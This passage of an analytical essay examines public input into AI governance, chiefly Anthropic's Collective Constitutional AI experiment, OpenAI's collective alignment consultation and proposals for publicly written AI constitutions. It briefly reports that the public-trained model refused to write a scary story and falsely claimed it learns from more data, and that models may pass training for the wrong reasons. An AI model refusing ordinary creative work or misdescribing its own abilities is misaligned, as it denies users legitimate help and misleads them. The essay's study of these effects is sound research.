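In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) proposes extending a similar process to other important government algorithms. Green reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and found that they relied heavily on people to check algorithms' output. Most research suggests that people are bad at this, because they follow wrong predictions and override right ones. Green argues that requiring such checks can make a harmful system look safe and lets managers blame frontline staff when the system fails.

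The proposal first requires the agency to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all. The agency must show that the algorithm is reliable, that the decision does not depend too much on individual judgment, and that staff have used the algorithm well in experiments. The proposal would ban some uses outright. The agency must then publish this justification and win approval from the public or an elected body before using the algorithm.

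Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which the city council votes on surveillance technologies after a public discussion. State and federal agencies could instead follow notice and comment, the American procedure for making regulations. An agency publishes a proposal, accepts comments and explains how its final rule takes them into account. Courts often consider whether it did so. Notice and comment gives people a stronger claim to an answer than M-25-21 does, but the agency still makes the decision.

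Earlier cases show weaknesses in both versions. Benefit applicants are a small share of voters, so an elected council might readily approve a system that most of them oppose. Notice and comment favours people who are already organized, such as the lung patients. Review also takes time, which can be harmful if the new algorithm is better than the old one, as the kidney reform showed. Green partly avoids this problem by limiting the process to high-stakes uses, but delay can also do the most harm there.

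A single vote before adoption would also not cover later changes to the objective. If a council had approved the AFST in 2016, it would have had no say when the county changed the target and the cut-off rules. To keep control of the objective, it would need to vote again each time either changed.

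## Public input into the constitutions of general AI models

General AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write letters, explain medical results and produce computer code. They have no single target variable that a city council could vote on, unlike a model that only ranks welfare applications. Their developers describe the behaviour they want in a constitution, a written set of principles that they use to train or direct a model. Two companies have asked the public for help with these documents, though both kept the final decision. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organization, trained a model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had voted on. In 2025, OpenAI asked a similar number of people in 19 countries to judge its models' answers.

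### How a constitution shapes a model

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which leaves it able to produce almost anything, including threats. They then adjust it to give better answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid raters compare pairs of answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, gives some of this comparing to an AI model:

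1. The model being trained writes two answers to a prompt, often one meant to provoke a harmful reply.
2. An AI model reads both answers and a principle such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive", then picks one.
3. Many of these choices train a scoring model, which learns to give high scores to the kind of answer the principles favour.
4. Further training adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher.

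*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this method is easier for the public to understand and debate, because anyone can read the principles, whereas raters' choices are opaque. But an AI model still decides what counts as threatening in each pair of answers. In the 2023 experiment, the models were still trained to be helpful using human comparisons, and the constitution guided only the harmlessness training.

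### Asking 1,002 Americans for rules

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 people through a survey company. The sample matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and geography, but the company's data did not allow them to match it by race.

The researchers also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced many useless submissions. Participants had to have read news about generative AI in the past four months and discussed it with friends or family in the past month. The researchers assumed that this would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of a product have never discussed it, and their views may differ from those of people who have.

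Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The instructions said that voters would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". Each person had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution.

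Participants contributed 1,127 statements, and the researchers cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant. They counted a statement that the AI should report illegal activity as irrelevant because the model had no way to report anything. Excluding it was reasonable for a training experiment, but it meant that participants could influence what the model wrote, not which systems Anthropic connected it to.

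### A score that rewards agreement across groups

The researchers then had to choose among the statements. They wanted principles that people with different outlooks could accept, so they used software that placed people who voted alike close together on a map and divided them into two groups. A statement's group-aware consensus score (GAC) is the share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other:

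GAC = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Average of the two | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 90% | 40% | 65% | 0.36 |
| Statement 2 | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

Statement 2 scores higher although both statements have the same average support. If the two groups' support is m + d and m − d, the score is m² − d², so any gap between the groups lowers it. Here m is 0.65, and d is 0.25 for statement 1, which gives a score of 0.4225 − 0.0625 = 0.36.

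An ordinary vote could produce the opposite result. The paper lists 708 people in group A and 386 in group B, although these add up to more than the 1,002 participants it reports elsewhere. With groups of those sizes, 72% of all voters would support statement 1 and 65% would support statement 2.

A statement needed more than a bare majority to be included, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule. The lowest score among the included statements was 0.723, so at least 72% of each group had to agree with a statement, even if everyone in the other group did.

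The rule favors statements that few people object to. The final list included instructions to choose the response that "has the most good qualities" and the one that "is most acceptable", which give the model little guidance. A "pass" vote also lowers a statement's score as much as a "disagree" vote does, which puts unfamiliar or complicated ideas at a disadvantage.

The process leaves out statements that divide the groups. It rejected both a statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights and one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The constitution therefore does not settle which should come first, but users will still ask the model about taxes and vaccine mandates. The final list also omits statements about prioritizing marginalized communities and about protecting offensive speech, which the researchers had written to start the discussion.

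Huang and colleagues chose this score partly to prevent a "tyranny of the majority". It protects a group that votes differently on many statements, but not people who share a rare need and otherwise vote like everyone else. A principle about accessibility for disabled people was included because most participants in both groups supported it. If they had been indifferent, strong support from disabled participants would not have been enough to include it.

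The scores are also less exact than the three decimal places to which they are reported. The 275 statements received an average of 139 votes each, of which about 50 would have come from the smaller group if everyone voted equally often. With 50 votes, a measured agreement of 85% could easily be wrong by 10 percentage points. Statements near the threshold may have been included or excluded by chance.

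### From statements to principles

The researchers counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. This kept the two documents comparable and reduced the risk that training would fail. The cutoff score of 0.723 was therefore not a judgment about how much agreement was enough, and it would have been lower if the existing constitution had been longer.

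They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which left 75 principles. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". At least five principles closely follow statements the researchers had supplied, such as the one against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty. Huang and colleagues think the supplied statements made little difference, because only the first voters were especially likely to see them.

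The merging also removed any sign of how much an idea mattered to people. Participants asked in many different ways for the AI to be truthful, and merging their statements hid this repetition. Anthropic's own constitution, by contrast, repeats ideas and uses the word "harmless" six times. Unlike the goals in the lung allocation score, the public's principles had no weights, so being "most creative" counted as much as being least likely to threaten humanity. The model had to resolve any conflict between them.

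About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, balance and accessibility, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. It had no equivalent of the four principles in Anthropic's version about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or poorer countries, although the researchers had offered participants a statement about respecting non-Western perspectives. Americans had less reason to ask for this than some people who would use such a model in other countries.

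### How the public's model behaved

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. They tested both models on general knowledge and school mathematics, and paid people to compare the models' answers.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
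| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. A 22-point lead means raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution in about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues describe the models as equivalent, which is fair for most purposes. However, the difference was just large enough to be statistically significant.

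One test of social bias uses questions that don't give enough information to answer them, to measure whether a model falls back on stereotypes. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a relatively large improvement for disability. Its principles on accessibility may have helped. It may also have been more likely to answer that it could not tell, since many of its principles favour impartiality.

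A third test supports that explanation. The public model's answers to political survey questions matched the views of every American political group less closely, by two to three percentage points. The researchers think this was because it declined to give an opinion more often. People had asked for a neutral model, and a neutral model does not score especially well for any group on this measure.

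A principle can have effects that its supporters may not have wanted. The public constitution favoured the "least scary" response, and the public model refused to write a scary story about death. The constitution also favoured responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked the public model whether it could learn new things, it answered "Absolutely!" and claimed to get smarter with more data. The other model explained that its knowledge did not change after training. The voters had presumably wanted a model that corrects its errors, and the same constitution required the model to be truthful.

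Participants could not have anticipated this, because they voted on statements without seeing any answers. The researchers acknowledge that it would have helped to show participants examples of a model's behaviour and to let them discuss the statements. Boston's parents similarly supported later high school starts before seeing a timetable.

Anthropic kept its own constitution instead of adopting the public one, but it added a principle on disability from the experiment when it released its Claude 3 models in 2024.

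### OpenAI asks people to rank answers

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation that began with examples instead of principles. About 1,000 people took part, a third of whom lived in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

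Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and gave their reasons. OpenAI had chosen the prompts and generated the answers to represent different opinions. The participants did not review the Model Spec.

To compare participants' rankings with its Model Spec, OpenAI had one of its models read the document and rank the same answers. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

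The 80% is weaker evidence of support for the Model Spec than it may seem. OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, and it acknowledges that this probably influenced how the model interpreted the document. The model's rankings could therefore have matched people's partly because of that training. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec and measuring how far agreement falls, but its account doesn't include that figure.

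OpenAI then looked for changes that would bring the document closer to people's views. A researcher read the responses and proposed changes. Separately, an AI model found disagreements, drafted changes and tested whether they improved agreement. The researcher noticed subtler points, for example that people would want a model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, but could not have read the responses of a much larger group. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which proposals to accept.

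| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify that political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever its topic or subject | Adopted | The existing wording was unclear |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Declined | Risk of political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Safeguards needed more research and product work |

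OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reports these decisions, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives a similar account. OwnYourAI describes the first as one of several changes, so OpenAI may have adopted others. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content". The new text allows political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience" but still forbids exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.

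The adopted change required little of OpenAI, since it clarified an existing policy. The company had a good reason for refusing tailored political content. Participants considered each prompt on its own, and a message that seems harmless to one reader can be dangerous when a campaign sends millions of versions. But OpenAI did not put this objection to the participants and ask again. It also did not check the final proposals with them, and it acknowledges that it may have misread what they wanted.

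The two companies' methods have opposite weaknesses. Anthropic's participants agreed on broad principles without seeing the answers those principles would produce, while OpenAI's participants saw real answers but somebody else had to infer a principle from their choices. OpenAI's participants disagreed about politics and sex, which suggests that some of the consensus on Polis came from the general wording of the principles, although the two groups of participants were different.

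### Turning reasons into criteria

OpenAI used responses from the same participants in a later project. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts. Participants rated some ready-made criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this") and could also write their own.

The criteria often conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. The researchers kept both in their full data set, but neither is in the shorter version they also made, which has up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

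A study of 982 people and 140 prompts tested whether the criteria predicted which new answers people would prefer. Given a pair of answers, individuals preferred the one that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The scores matched the group's combined ranking for about 75% of pairs. Written criteria can therefore predict what a group prefers on average and still often be wrong about what an individual user prefers.

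### Who writes the current constitutions

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the company was moving from a simple list of principles towards explaining why Claude should behave in certain ways. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) reports that the document is 84 pages long and addressed mainly to Claude. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to produce training examples and rank answers.

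According to The Decoder, Anthropic sought comments on Claude's constitution from earlier versions of Claude and from outside experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* also mentions the experts. Neither article describes a public survey or vote. Experts can spot contradictions that a survey would miss, but these experts were not chosen to represent the people who use Claude or are affected by its answers.

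The new format would also make another exercise like the one in 2023 harder to run, because people can't vote line by line on an argument that runs for pages the way they can vote in a few seconds on "The AI should be kind." A citizens' jury with several days to read the document and question the people who wrote it might be able to assess it. The reasons in the document would help, because jurors could reject a reason as well as a rule.

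OpenAI's staff write the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says anyone at the company can propose changes and representatives of several departments approve the final version. The company says it has made many changes in response to public feedback from comment forms, published criticism and organized consultations, but outsiders have no power to block a change.

### How far written principles predict behaviour

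Public influence over a constitution matters only if the constitution influences the model. Huang and colleagues found differences between the models that were consistent with the two constitutions, but they had no direct measure of whether a model followed its principles. Two of the researchers wrote prompts to bring out differences, so the examples show that the models can differ, but not how often they do.

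One of those examples is ambiguous. The researchers asked the public model whether it agreed with a principle from its own constitution, against giving information without high confidence that it is valid. The answer was yes, and the researchers counted this as a match. But the same answer included an argument that withholding or qualifying information because of low confidence could limit transparency, so the model may have misapplied the principle it endorsed.

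A few general principles may account for much of a constitution's effect. *C3AI* (2025) summarizes earlier research in which models trained on a handful of general principles about the good of humanity were relatively harmless, while specific principles gave finer control. If so, replacing one long list of principles with another may change a model less than expected, especially when half the ideas are the same. *C3AI* also noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model follows individual principles in its constitution. The clearest test would be to train two models whose constitutions differ by a single principle, then compare their answers to many prompts where that principle should matter.

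Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude's answers might not always live up to the constitution. The company also has some specialized models that the constitution does not fully fit, according to *Claude's Constitution* (2026). A government that buys an AI system would need to ask whether it is getting one of these specialized models.

OpenAI gives several reasons why its models do not fully follow the Model Spec. The document usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead, so some gaps are deliberate. Training can also accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can't cover every situation. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

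In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of tests that uses a small number of examples to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible. OpenAI reports broad improvement over successive models, a little of which comes from judging older models by newer rules. The tests can find large gaps, but they have too few examples for each statement to measure how often a model breaks a rule in unusual conversations.

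### The case for a public constitution

*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) argues that companies should not write the constitutions of AI models alone. AI increasingly affects what people read, how governments make decisions and who gets resources, and people will not automatically accept that power as legitimate.

The first problem is opacity, meaning that people can't follow how a complex model reaches a decision. A published constitution helps because the public can debate its general principles, but it does little to explain individual decisions. Rejected applicants, for example, won't learn why a model turned them down by reading that it should be fair.

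The second problem is that a company's principles do not come from any political community. Abiri compares Anthropic's constitution with the Oversight Board that Facebook set up to review its decisions on users' posts. Such a body's authority comes from a company, however careful its reasoning is. Anthropic also writes its constitution for humanity in general, which has no parliament that could approve or reject it.

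Abiri therefore proposes that each country or other jurisdiction write its own AI constitution, which companies would have to use, or have strong incentives to use, in training their most advanced models. The process would have four stages:

- The government teaches people about AI and what a constitution does.
- The public contributes ideas and concerns through hearings, online consultations or similar methods.
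- A smaller group of experts, officials and representatives drafts the text in private, so that its members can compromise.
- The public debates the draft and approves it, perhaps in a referendum or through an elected body.

Both companies' exercises reached the second stage, and company staff then drafted the text. Neither company put the final text to a public vote. The fourth stage would have let participants object to the principle about learning, or to OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content.

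Abiri treats the proposal as a thought experiment and assumes that Constitutional AI works as its developers claim. The evidence so far supports only a weaker version of that assumption. This gap matters because Abiri also argues that a constitution's legitimacy depends on citizens believing that it makes decisions fairer, whether or not it does. If a country held a referendum and its models then did not follow part of the text, public trust would be based on a false belief. The government would need to test whether the models follow the constitution and publish the results, as well as hold the vote.

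A legal duty to train models on a national constitution might let an elected government give citizens a say, but an authoritarian government could use it to make every model repeat official views. Letting companies write the constitutions avoids this risk but leaves a great deal of influence with a few companies.

Others want public bodies that are independent of AI companies and national governments. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, September 2026) called for a global citizens' assembly on how fast to develop the most powerful systems. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that published a white paper in July 2026, wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to become part of international AI governance. Either proposal could give people a say over questions that a constitution leaves out, such as whether to build a model at all.

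### A model with no single public

Suresh and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024). Participation usually starts from a particular use and the people it affects. Patients could argue about kidney allocation because they knew what the algorithm did and what they stood to lose. A general model has no single use, so nobody can list the people it will affect or show them in advance what the consequences of a principle would be.

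Even a principle that everybody supports can mean different things depending on where the model is used. The public constitution included a principle that the model should be as helpful to the user as possible. When somebody uses the model to write a job application, the user is the person with the most at stake. In a welfare office, the user may be an investigator, and the person applying for benefits, who has the most at stake, may never see the model.

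If Anthropic repeated its exercise with ten national groups instead of two opinion groups, a statement would need more support within each group to reach the same score. The score multiplies the groups' support rates, so a statement with 85% support in each of two groups scores about 0.72, but one with 85% support in each of ten scores only 0.20. To reach 0.72 with ten groups, it would need nearly 97% support in every one. The company could lower the score required for adoption, but then it could adopt principles that most people in one country reject.

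One reply, from Abiri, is that each jurisdiction should write its own constitution. This would give the document a definite public, but the model would still have thousands of uses within each jurisdiction. Another reply is that some behaviour matters in almost every use. People everywhere have an interest in whether a model tells the truth, admits uncertainty and says that it is an AI. Both companies also found wide agreement on these subjects, so a general consultation can reasonably settle them.

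The people affected by a particular use could then make the more contested choices. The Model Spec already separates a small number of fixed rules from a larger number of defaults that developers who build on OpenAI's models and the users of their products can change.

But this arrangement ranks instructions only from OpenAI, developers and users. If a child welfare office used such a model to summarize calls to its hotline, the office or its supplier would be the developer and the hotline worker would be the user. The parents described in the summary would be neither, so they could influence the summary only if, before writing its instructions, the office asked them what a fair summary of a family should include.
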